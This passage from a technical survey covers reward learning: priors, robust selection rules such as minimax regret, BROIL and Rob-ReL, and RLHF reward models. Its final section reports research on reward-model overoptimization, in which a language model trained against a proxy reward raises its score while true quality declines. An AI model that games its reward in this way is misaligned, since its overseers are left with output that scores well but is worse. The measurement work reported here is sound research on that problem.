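b̄ = (2/3) ∫ (a² − 1)/2 da = −2/9

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In deployment A is worth 5/9, and C is worth 2 · 5/9 − 3 · 2/9 = 4/9, so the robot picks A by a narrow margin.

| Policy | Average return | Average regret | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.56 | 0.59 | 4 |
| Always C | 0.44 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Always N | 0 | 1.15 | 5 |
| C with probability 4/7, otherwise A | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1.71 |

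The last row is the minimax-regret policy. Its average return is 0.06 lower than A's, but its exploitability is less than half of A's. A mixture's average return lies between those of the policies it combines, so the average rule never requires randomising and does not provide this kind of reduction in exploitability.

The proof covers only the plain average of regret. If the designer averaged squared regret instead, which gives large losses more weight, the robot's best policy would be close to a fair coin toss between A and C. Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for a family of ways to combine the losses from different starting states, but linearity justifies it only for sums and weighted sums.

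The robot's choice also depends on the limits of the box. If the most harm a crossing could do were 0.9 instead of 1, C would be worth 0.05 more than A on average, and the robot would pick C.

### A uniform prior is not neutral about behaviour

Giving equal weight to every reward in the box implies expectations about what the demonstrator will do, even before the designer sees any behaviour. The box has area 4. A is the best training option in a region of area 3/2, B is best in another region of area 3/2, and N is best in the remaining region of area 1, where both weights are negative. The designer therefore expects the demonstrator to choose A, B and N with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4.

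The imbalance can be larger when actions affect which state comes next. Lazzati and Metelli describe an agent that can stay in one state or move permanently to a second, where it has two actions. This gives four deterministic policies. If the agent is very patient, staying is optimal only when its reward is higher than both rewards in the second state. If all the rewards are uniform and independent, this happens only a third of the time, simply because the second state offers two chances of a high reward. Each of the two policies that stay is therefore optimal with probability 1/6, and each of the two that move with probability 1/3.

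Rewards that depend only on the state, which Ramachandran and Amir use, can rule out a behaviour. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or switch between two states. Switching every time is optimal only if the two states have exactly the same reward, which has probability zero under a uniform prior. A designer with this prior would be certain, before observing anything, that nobody prefers to keep switching.

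Lazzati and Metelli also show that, for exactly optimal demonstrators, the bias disappears on average if the transitions are drawn uniformly at random. This result doesn't help a designer who already knows the environment, and it doesn't hold for the softmax models.

### Equal weight for every policy

Lazzati and Metelli replace the limits on rewards with limits on v and g, the state values and action advantages that make up every fitting reward. For an exactly optimal demonstrator, they allow each v(s) to lie between −C₁k and C₁k, and the advantage of each rejected action between −C₂ and 0. C₁ and C₂ are constants, while k depends on the policy.

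The factor k is what makes the prior neutral. Converting values and advantages into rewards stretches volume, and the amount of stretching differs between policies. It equals the determinant of the matrix I − γP, where P holds the transition probabilities under the policy. Lazzati and Metelli set k to this determinant raised to the power −1/n, where n is the number of states. Since there are n values to limit, the factors of k multiply to cancel the stretching exactly. With m actions per state, the rewards that make any given deterministic policy optimal then have volume

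(2C₁)ⁿ · C₂ⁿ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾

which is the same for every policy. In the softmax models, the policy already fixes the advantages and only the values can vary. The stretching doesn't depend on the policy there, so fixed limits are enough, provided C₂ is large enough to allow for the demonstrator's rarest actions. If the constants are large enough, the new set also contains the whole of the original box.

The averages follow with almost no calculation. The limits on v are symmetric around zero, so v averages to zero and drops out of the average reward. What remains is the average advantage. After rescaling, which doesn't affect the best policy, the average rewards are:

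| Demonstrator | Average reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 1 if the demonstrator takes a in s, 0 for other actions in visited states, 1/m in unvisited states |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann | log(π(a\|s) / max_a′ π(a′\|s)) |

The softmax formulas assume that the demonstrator reaches every state. The value 1/m appears because nothing is known about an unvisited state, so each of its m actions is best in an equal share of the policies that fit.

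None of these formulas contains the transition probabilities. A learner can compute the rewards from recorded demonstrations alone, by noting which actions the demonstrator took or counting how often the demonstrator took each one, without sampling from a posterior or solving a planning problem.

For an exactly optimal demonstrator with a deterministic policy, one visit to a state reveals everything the formula needs. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the learner recovers the average reward exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

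N ≥ log(n_E/δ) / p_min

trajectories. Here n_E is the number of states the demonstrator can visit, and p_min is the smallest probability that a single trajectory reaches any one of them. With 20 such states, p_min of 0.1 and δ of 0.05, 60 trajectories are enough.

The softmax formulas need action frequencies, so they take far more data. For maximum causal entropy, the guarantee of an error of at most ε in every reward requires

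N ≥ 16 log²(4nm/δ) / (p_min · ε² · π_min)

where π_min is a lower limit on the probability of any action. With the same numbers, five actions, ε of 0.1 and π_min of 0.05, the bound is about 26 million trajectories. A worst-case bound of this kind usually overstates what a learner needs, though rare actions do take many observations. An error of ε in the rewards changes the best achievable return by at most ε/(1 − γ) when occupancies are not normalised.

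### What neutrality does not settle

The new prior changes the delivery robot's choice. N is fixed at zero, so limits on the advantages are enough. If each rejected option can be worth at most 1 less than the best one, the rewards that fit the choice of A satisfy

0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ a − b ≤ 1.

This region and the corresponding regions for B and N each have area 1, so each option is now equally likely in advance. At the centroid, (1/2, 0), C is worth 1 in deployment and A is worth 1/2, so the robot picks C. The box prior includes rewards such as (1, −1), where B is worse than A by 2, and those rewards lower its average reward for crossings.

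Equal probabilities alone don't explain the switch. A designer could shrink the original polygon by a factor of 0.82 and do the same for B. All three regions would then have area 1, but the centroid for A would still lie in the direction (5, −2), and the robot would pick A. Once the demonstrator's behaviour is known, the total weight on the rewards that fit it cancels, so only its spread among them matters. Lazzati and Metelli's spread is simple and gives convenient formulas, but other spreads are just as neutral about the demonstrated policy and lead to different behaviour.

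The prior is also neutral only in the environment where the designer defines neutrality. Lazzati and Metelli prove that their prior can favour some policies over others in other environments. For the robot, the prior that makes A, B and N equally likely in training gives C a probability of 0.475 of being the best deployment option, compared with 0.4 for N and 0.125 for A.

They use such a prior to choose a policy that is less optimistic than one based on an arbitrary fitting reward and less cautious than the minimax regret policy. They don't claim that anyone's true reward was drawn from it. The rule minimises regret averaged over the chosen weights, so that average predicts actual losses only if the weights match what designers want.

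### Replaying the demonstration

Planning with these average rewards often means repeating the demonstrated actions. Suppose a Boltzmann demonstrator visits every state. In each state, the average reward is zero for the demonstrator's most frequent action and negative for any less frequent one. An agent that always takes the most frequent action earns a total of zero, and no policy can earn more, whatever the transitions are. The best policy in any new environment is therefore the one that was optimal in the old one, as Lazzati and Metelli prove. The same holds for an exactly optimal demonstrator who visits every state.

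In the training environment, the best policy for the average reward is also optimal for the true reward if the behavioural model is correct. If the environment changes, that policy can be badly wrong. Suppose the demonstrator in the hall with two rooms went right because room R contained something valuable, and a builder then swaps the doors. The average reward is still 1 for the action "right", so the agent goes right and walks into room L.

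Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same behaviour on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with actions for moving in four directions or staying put. In the deployment environment, each movement action was reversed, so "left" moved the agent right. One demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. An agent planning with the average reward tried to take the same actions in the same cells, although "right" now moved it left. It behaved much like a policy built to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, as closely as the new environment allowed. The main difference was that the matching policy gave more weight to cells where the demonstrator spent more time, while the average reward treated all visited cells alike. Simulations with a randomising demonstrator gave similar results.

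These simulations show what the rule does, but they don't measure how much reward it loses, because they compare policies with each other and not against a true reward. Whether the agent should replay the action depends on why the demonstrator pressed "right". If the demonstrator wanted to reach a particular cell, an agent that replays the action goes the wrong way. If the action itself mattered, for example because it used less fuel, replaying it may be correct. The demonstrations fit both explanations, but an agent that maximizes the average reward acts as if the second were true.

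The maximum-entropy version, log π, also gives lower rewards where the demonstrator's choices varied. Where the demonstrator chose evenly between two actions, each earns log ½, about −0.69. Where the demonstrator nearly always made the same choice, that choice earns just below zero. An agent in a new environment may therefore avoid places where the demonstrator's behaviour varied, even if it varied only because several options were equally good. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine had earlier found that log π could lead to errors in new environments, and they added assumptions about the reward to obtain one that transferred better. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this result, but defend log π as the choice that minimises average error when no such assumptions are available.

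The average reward is more useful when the agent cannot repeat the demonstration, for example because some cells are now off limits. The agent can still use this reward to look for a permitted route back to states where it can do what the demonstrator did. Assumptions about structure help more, such as the two shared weights that let the delivery robot evaluate C. Lazzati and Metelli use formulas that treat every state and action separately, and leave larger or continuous problems, which need some such structure, to future work.

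Replaying a demonstrator's behavior also preserves its mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from several imperfect demonstrators and keep only the rewards under which each one is within a stated amount of optimal. They can also require actions that nobody demonstrated to be strictly worse than the best ones, which moves the choice into the interior of the feasible set, much as averaging does. They then select the remaining reward that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a poor baseline policy. In one test, demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, each knowing only one. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the learned reward by 0.389 on average. With all 20, the gap was 0.043, while a maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55. The method needs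 upper limits on the demonstrators' errors, which a designer may have to guess.

### Between the average and the worst case

A policy can have a high average return and still have a small chance of disaster. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) proposes a rule, BROIL, that lets the designer decide how much such outcomes should count. BROIL uses a measure from finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent of the posterior when α is 0.95.

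For a continuous distribution of returns X, the value at risk, VaR, is the return that X exceeds with probability α, and

CVaR(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR(X)]

A definition that also works for a finite sample of rewards is

CVaR(X) = max over σ of {σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)}

At α = 0, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. VaR is less suitable because it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below the threshold are, and because finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard.

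BROIL maximises κ · (average return) + (1 − κ) · CVaR, where the designer chooses κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 1, it is the average-reward rule. Given sampled rewards r₁, …, r_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, a linear programme finds the policy:

maximise κ Σ pᵢJᵢ + (1 − κ) · [σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)]

subject to Jᵢ = Σ d(s,a) · rᵢ(s,a), zᵢ ≥ σ − Jᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

together with the usual constraints that make d an occupancy measure. Each zᵢ measures how far the return under reward i falls below the threshold σ. A second version subtracts the demonstrator's return from each Jᵢ, so that it limits losses relative to the demonstrated behaviour. With κ = 0 and α close to 1, that version approaches the policy with the largest safety margin over the sampled rewards.

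For the delivery robot, the box prior makes BROIL choose A at every κ, because A has the higher average return and the higher CVaR. With the neutral prior and α = 0.95, C has the higher average return, 1 against 0.5, but its CVaR is −2.18 against 0.025 for A. The robot then always picks A if κ is below 0.74, always picks C if κ is above 0.82, and randomises in between.

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory that must decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is cheaper on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. With 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99, the policy for the average reward never replaced anything. With κ = 0, the policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so earlier. Intermediate values of κ greatly improved the worst 1 per cent of outcomes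 and only slightly reduced the average return.

In the second test, a demonstrator crossed a small grid on white cells only, which didn't show how bad red cells were. The agent then had to act in a corner the demonstrator never visited, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. The policy for the average reward took the shortcut. The cautious policy scored relative to the demonstrator avoided all red cells when κ was low. The other cautious policy crossed one red cell even at κ = 0, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a short route limits that risk. The two cautious policies differed because their losses were measured from different zero points.

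Both versions of BROIL outperformed maximum-entropy IRL and a linear-programming variant of Syed and Schapire's method, whose policies often wandered before reaching the exit. The comparison favoured BROIL in two ways. Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the posterior samples that BROIL had optimised over, rather than on a separate true reward. They also ran Syed and Schapire's method without specifying which features were good, and in that case it can at best match the demonstrator's totals.

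Solving the linear programme for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop once the sampled rewards were available, but producing the samples usually means solving a planning problem for each one. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces the linear programme with gradient-based training to handle problems with continuous states and actions or unknown transitions.

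BROIL protects only against rewards that have enough weight in the posterior. If a reward under which the policy would be disastrous has a very low prior probability and the demonstrations provide no evidence about it, that reward may not appear among 2,000 samples. In that case, no value of κ will make the policy avoid the disaster.

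## The reward with the smallest possible error, and whether one reward is enough

BROIL and the average-reward rule both need weights on the rewards that fit the data. A designer with no basis for choosing weights can instead choose the reward whose largest possible error is smallest. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat this choice as one case of a general problem, in which the meaning of "error" depends on how the designer plans to use the result.

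### A loss for each use

In their framework, a use consists of a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad output x is if r is the true reward. Four common uses are:

| Use | Output x | Loss if r is the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in a new environment | a policy | regret of x under r |
| Imitating a demonstrator | a policy | difference between the demonstrator's return and that of x |
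| Measuring a preference between two policies | a number | distance of x from the true difference in return |
| Learning the reward itself | a reward | distance between x and r |

The learner then chooses the output that achieves

min over x of [max over r in F of L(r, x)]

Lazzati and Metelli call this value the uninformativeness of the data for that use. It is the smallest error that any output can guarantee, so another selection rule won't give a better guarantee. A designer who can't tolerate an error that large has to collect more data or accept the risk.

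In the table's first row, the rule is minimax regret, and the uninformativeness of the delivery robot's training data is 12/7. If the loss is the shortfall against the demonstrated behaviour, the rule picks the policy with the largest safety margin. Averaging over r instead of taking the maximum gives Ramachandran and Amir's approach.

The framework also softens the test that Skalse and colleagues proposed, under which an ambiguity is harmless only if all fitting rewards lead to the same result. Suppose two rewards fit the data. One gives three actions the values 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The best actions differ, so the ambiguity fails the test, yet an agent that always takes the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the first two actions equally, but that loses 0.5 if the first reward is true. Taking the first action ten times in eleven,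 and the second otherwise, limits the average loss to about 0.09 whichever reward is true.

### The centre of the smallest ball

When the output is a reward and the loss is a distance, the rule picks the Chebyshev centre, which is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the feasible set. The ball's radius is the largest possible error. The Chebyshev centre depends only on the set's most extreme members, unlike the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli use in their work on average rewards, which depends on how the whole set is spread out.

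For the delivery robot, the smallest circle around the polygon passes through (0, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). Its centre is (1/2, 0) and its radius is √5/2, or about 1.12. Under the reward at the centre, C is worth 1 and A is worth 1/2, so the robot picks C.

Textbooks on optimisation often use "Chebyshev centre" to mean the centre of the largest ball that fits inside a set. The two centres can lead to different behaviour. The largest circle inside the polygon has a radius of 1/2, and its centre can be anywhere between (1/2, −0.5) and (1/2, −0.21). The robot picks A under all of these rewards. The centre of an inscribed ball is as far as possible from the constraints, which protects against small errors in them, but it doesn't minimise the distance to the true reward.

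A small error in the reward does not imply a small regret. The reward (1/2, 0) is never more than 1.12 from the true one, but the robot that maximises it has an exploitability of 3. The reward (1, 1) can be twice as far from the true one, since its distance from (0, −1) is √5, but it leads to the same choice and so has the same exploitability. Regret depends on how much an error in the reward changes the options' returns. C differs from A by one parcel and three crossings, so an error of 1.12 in the weights can shift the comparison between them by up to 1.12 × √10, or about 3.5.

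Conversely, two rewards can be far apart and still work equally well for planning. In the hall with two rooms, the true reward and the shaped one differ by 9 for going left and by 10 for leaving L, a Euclidean distance of about 13.5. Yet in training, an agent can plan with either one and lose nothing.

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) measures error by angle, which ignores the scale of the reward. Its rule is to plan with the circumcentre, the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any direction that fits the data. If this largest angle, α, is less than 90 degrees, the regret is at most sin α, on a scale where 1 is the largest regret possible. For every such α, there is a feasible set for which no policy can guarantee less regret.

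The robot's fitting rewards point in directions that span 135 degrees, from (0, −1) to (1, 1). The circumcentre points midway between these, towards (0.92, −0.38), so α is 67.5 degrees and the robot picks A. If all rewards have length 1, A's regret is at most √10 · sin α, or 2.92, and its actual worst regret is 2.83. C's worst regret is 3, so A is the better single choice on this scale. With the original limits of −1 and 1, the reward (1, 1) is longer than (0, −1), which gives the missed gain more weight and makes C the better choice.

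| Measure of error | Selected reward | Choice | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | (1/2, 0) | C | 3 |
| Largest error in either weight | (a, 0) for any a from 0 to 1 | C, or any option if a = 0 | 3, or 5 if a = 0 |
| Angle | any multiple of (0.92, −0.38) | A | 4 |
| Regret in deployment | any reward that makes C the only best option | C | 3 |

The exploitabilities in the table use the original limits. The second row shows that the centre need not be unique and can be the zero reward.

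### How much the centre can gain

Lazzati and Metelli compare the centre with an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, which they say most existing algorithms return. In the worst case, the arbitrary reward and the true reward are at opposite ends of the set, so the error equals the set's diameter.

The first version of *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of a driver who is late and does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. Two rewards fit this behavior, one implying that the driver always speeds and the other that the driver speeds only when late. If an observer uses either reward to predict the driver's speed on a day when there is no hurry, the prediction could be wrong by 50 km/h. A prediction of 75 km/h is wrong by only 25 km/h, whichever reward is true.

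Neither fitting reward predicts 75, so any reward that does must lie outside the feasible set. The observer knows that the prediction is wrong and the most it can be wrong by. Whether it is useful depends on the loss. A traffic planner estimating braking distances might accept it, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the driver will obey the limit, because it is halfway between the two possibilities.

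The centre can lie outside the set even if the set is convex. One example is the set of all weighted averages of the four rewards [1, 1, 1], [−1, 1, 1], [1, −1, 1] and [1, 1, −1], with error measured as the largest mistake in any one number. The centre is [0, 0, 0], whose error is at most 1. The three numbers in any reward from the set add up to at least 1, so [0, 0, 0] is outside the set. The best reward inside the set is [1/3, 1/3, 1/3], whose error can reach 4/3. With Euclidean distance, the centre of a closed convex set always lies inside it.

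If the loss is a true metric, the centre can at most halve the worst error of an arbitrary choice. The proof takes one step. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two fitting rewards that are furthest apart. The centre is within the radius of both, so by the triangle inequality the distance between them is at most two radii. For Euclidean distance in n dimensions, Jung's theorem also guarantees a minimum gain:

radius ≤ diameter · √(n / (2(n + 1)))

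The square root is always below 0.71, so the centre reduces the worst error by at least 29 per cent. In the robot's case, the diameter is √5 and the radius is √5/2, so the centre reduces the worst error by 50 per cent, the maximum possible.

The limit of one half doesn't apply to regret, because regret isn't a metric. Lazzati and Metelli define the planning loss of a selected reward as the largest regret, under the true reward, of any policy that is optimal for the selected reward. This loss isn't symmetric: if the true reward is zero, the loss is zero whichever reward is selected, but if the selected reward is zero, every policy is optimal for it, so the agent may follow the worst policy available.

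They use this asymmetry to construct a case where choosing the centre removes the whole loss. Each step earns between 0 and 1, and the feasible set contains every reward that makes a certain policy π₁ optimal. An arbitrary choice from this set can select a reward that makes all policies optimal, and an agent that maximises it might earn nothing over H steps when it could have earned H. An agent that maximises a reward for which π₁ is the only optimal policy loses nothing, because π₁ is optimal under every reward in the set.

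The improvement from H to zero is therefore relative to a careless choice. Ng and Russell introduced the margin to avoid these uninformative rewards, and any reward with a positive margin in every state does equally well here. The construction also depends on a policy that is optimal under every fitting reward, and such a policy may not exist in a new environment. In the robot's deployment, an arbitrary choice can have an exploitability of 5 if the learner returns the zero reward and the robot does nothing. The best selected reward reduces this to 3.

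### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the third use in the table, which is measuring how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It accepts three kinds of evidence: demonstrations within a stated amount of optimal, comparisons between two trajectories, and comparisons between two policies. As an example of the last kind, which is new, a passenger could watch two drivers and say which one drives better, and the learner would infer the passenger's reward, not the drivers'.

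The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate how often each policy visits each state and action from recorded trajectories. Where there are demonstrations, explore their environment to estimate its transitions.
2. Find the largest difference in return, M, and the smallest, m, under any reward that fits the evidence.
3. Return the midpoint (M + m)/2 as the prediction and (M − m)/2 as the guaranteed error.

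The second step is manageable because the difference is linear in the reward and the feasible set is convex. Rob-ReL starts from the zero reward and alternates between small steps that move the reward towards a more extreme difference and small changes to the penalties on constraints that the reward violates.

For the robot's choice between C and A, the difference is a + 3b, which ranges from −3 to 4. The rule predicts that C is better by 0.5, which could be wrong by up to 3.5. As under minimax regret, a question about crossings is more useful than one about parcels. Learning whether crossings are good or bad would reduce the largest possible error to 2 with either answer, whereas learning whether a parcel is worth at least 0.5 could leave it at 3.25. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the evidence whose least helpful answer reduces this error the most.

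The amount of data and computation Rob-ReL needs provably grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and the horizon, provided that some reward satisfies every constraint with some margin. The designer therefore can't treat a demonstrator as exactly optimal, because no policy can do better than optimal, and has to allow for at least a small shortfall in the demonstrator's performance.

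The experiment uses a road with three lanes, where an agent called Alice values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The learner must estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps. The evidence is one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. After 1,200 iterations, Rob-ReL bounded the difference between −0.62 and 1.02. It predicted 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward that fit the data could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

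The prediction was much closer than the guarantee required, but the range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and transitions, so the experiment illustrates the optimisation but doesn't test how well Rob-ReL learns from limited data. According to the abstract of the version accepted at ICLR, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, simulations also characterise the algorithm's behaviour.

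In the paper's first version, from January 2025, the learner always produced a reward, and the loss was a distance between two rewards. Lazzati and Metelli described three algorithms there: CATY-ReL measures the worst error of a given reward, TRACTOR-ReL finds the best reward, and INFO-ReL calculates the error that remains. On the same road, the selected reward valued balls at 0.62, squares at 0.48 and triangles at 0.02. It predicted the same difference of 0.2 but wrongly ranked squares far above triangles.

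The September 2025 version allows any kind of output, and Rob-ReL returns the predicted difference directly. The first version had already shown that predicting this difference doesn't require a reward, and that a designer with two uses generally needs a different reward for each. Lazzati and Metelli still see reasons to output a reward, for example when the designer doesn't yet know which trajectories or policies will need evaluating.

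### Can one reward replace a robust policy?

A single reward is convenient because any planner can optimise it. But every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so if the designer judges a reward by its most exploitable optimal policy, no reward can do better than the best deterministic policy. For the robot, the best deterministic policy has an exploitability of 3, while the minimax-regret mixture, which picks C with probability 4/7 and A otherwise, has an exploitability of 12/7.

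Even so, the mixture is optimal for one of the fitting rewards. To find this reward, return to the worst-case rule's game against an adversary, now played for regret. If the adversary had to commit to one reward and the agent knew which, the agent would have no regret. So let the adversary randomise too, and tell the agent only the probabilities. Von Neumann's theorem then applies, because the average regret is linear in both players' probabilities:

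min over π of [max over q of E_q[Regret(π, r)]] = max over q of [min over π of E_q[Regret(π, r)]]

Here q is the adversary's distribution over rewards, and E_q is the average under it. The left-hand side is the minimax regret, because for a fixed policy no distribution over rewards gives a higher average regret than the single worst reward. On the right-hand side, the agent's best reply to any fixed q is a policy that is optimal for the average reward under q.

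The adversary's best distribution gives (0, −1) a probability of 4/7 and (1, 1) a probability of 3/7. The average reward is

4/7 · (0, −1) + 3/7 · (1, 1) = (3/7, −1/7)

The average reward fits the data because the feasible set is convex. The best return is 0 under (0, −1) and 5 under (1, 1), which gives a weighted average of 15/7. The best return under the average reward is only 3/7. The difference, 12/7, equals the exploitability of the mixture.

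But under (3/7, −1/7), A and C are both worth exactly 3/7, so the mixture is optimal, and so is every other split of the probability between them. A planner that breaks the tie in favour of A has an exploitability of 4, and one that favours C has 3. The reward doesn't give the planner a reason to use 4/7. Changing the reward slightly doesn't help, because it makes one of the two options strictly better, and the planner then always chooses that one.

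The same problem arises whenever a robust policy has to randomise. An agent that maximises return will randomise between two actions only if they are equally good, so a reward that makes the policy optimal must make those actions tie. The designer therefore has to pass on the policy, or at least a rule for breaking ties, along with the reward. A deterministic robust policy needs no such tie. For instance, when C is the best option under every remaining reward, a single reward such as (1, 1) is enough.

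An agent that chooses by softmax is a partial exception, because its reward determines its probabilities. With λ = 0.1, the reward (1, −0.324) makes the robot pick C about 57 per cent of the time, A about 43 per cent and N almost never, which is the minimax-regret mixture. But this match depends on both λ and the options available. If λ is 0.01 instead, the robot picks C 95 per cent of the time and its exploitability rises to 2.8. If λ stays at 0.1 but a designer reuses the reward where C involves four crossings instead of three, the robot picks C only 5 per cent of the time. Its exploitability is then about 4.8, whereas a mixture calculated for the new options would reduce it to 2.2.

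## Learned reward models for language models

Developers of language models usually rely on a single learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to these judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A reward model has millions or billions of weights, whereas the delivery robot's reward has two. The training also soon leads the language model to produce responses unlike any that people compared.

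### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂,

P(y₂ beats y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁)]))

This is the softmax with two options and λ = 1. A lead of 1 point means people choose the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. If people chose option A over N seven times in nine, and N over B two times in three, the formula would give the robot the same weights as before, 1.25 for a parcel and −0.69 for a crossing.

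The formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves the fit unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. This constant is the only form of potential shaping left when a prompt is the state, a complete response is the action and the episode then ends. It is harmless as long as the language model only chooses among responses to a given prompt. Harm can arise because the data also leave open the scores of responses that differ from the compared ones in ways that no comparison tested.

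The formula models human behaviour, so it can be wrong. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examine the usual version for short clips of behaviour, which compares the total reward in each clip. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total, although most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose comparing regret instead, meaning the value that each clip's actions lose relative to the best available ones. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Comparisons based on total reward can fail to do so, for example when people's judgements contain no noise. In a grid world, regret also predicted people's judgements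 better than total reward did.

The two versions are the same for complete responses to one prompt, because both responses start from the same state, end the episode and involve no random transitions. The objection would matter if people judged fragments, such as a few steps of a longer task.

### The selection rule hidden in training

Ordinary training applies a selection rule that nobody states. Suppose the score is r = u · h(x,y), where h is a fixed list of numbers that represents the response and u is a list of weights. After each comparison, gradient descent changes u by

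(step size) · (1 − P) · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ represent the preferred and rejected responses, and P is the probability that the current weights give to the recorded judgement. The weights can therefore move only along differences between compared responses. In every other direction, they keep their initial values.

If people compare only A with N, training adjusts a and leaves b at its initial value. If a ends at 1, the robot picks C when the initial b was above −1/3 and A when it was below. In this simple case, training selects the reward closest to the initial one among those that fit the comparisons.

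Under the same formula, a comparison between two responses with very different representations moves the weights further than one between similar responses, even if the model was equally wrong about both pairs. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) corrects for this by normalising each pair, which improved reward models across several base models and datasets, especially on fine distinctions.

If some choice of weights agrees with every judgement, long training moves the weights toward the maximum-margin direction, as it did for a demonstrator who never errs. *Position* (2026) describes the same result for some deep networks. But developers often stop after one or a few passes through the data, so the initial weights still affect the learned reward.

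That starting point is normally a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings. They then used each reward model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. In an earlier pair that another developer had trained on identical data, the top answers were versions of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one. The original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

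With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a gap remained between each model and one based on Qwen, a third language model. Two reward models that other researchers trained with a different method still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues tested mostly one-word answers, but they found the difference in ten widely used reward models as well as in their own. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias, a slight tendency for reward models to rank their own base model's outputs higher, whatever preference data they learned from.

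Architecture also affects how a reward model generalizes. An explicit reward model adds a layer that turns the language model's internal representation into a score. An implicit one computes the score from the language model's own probabilities, as λ · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the model before training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from six language models with the same data and loss. The implicit models were usually less accurate on reworded or translated responses, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

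Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit models' greater dependence on the exact wording of a response. Raising an implicit model's score for one response may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or lower it. They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a task about routes that visit every point of a network once, an implicit model recognised correct routes with 99.3 per cent accuracy, against 98.0 for an explicit one, but could not produce any correct routes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for rewordings that reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses without changing how people rank them.

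### What happens when a policy optimises the score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures how far a language model can optimise a learned reward before quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these. Because the gold model could score any response, they could see when a higher proxy score stopped meaning a higher gold score.

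They optimised each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which draws n responses from the original language model and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β log d)

with α and β depending on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

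Later work found the same pattern in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted them well.

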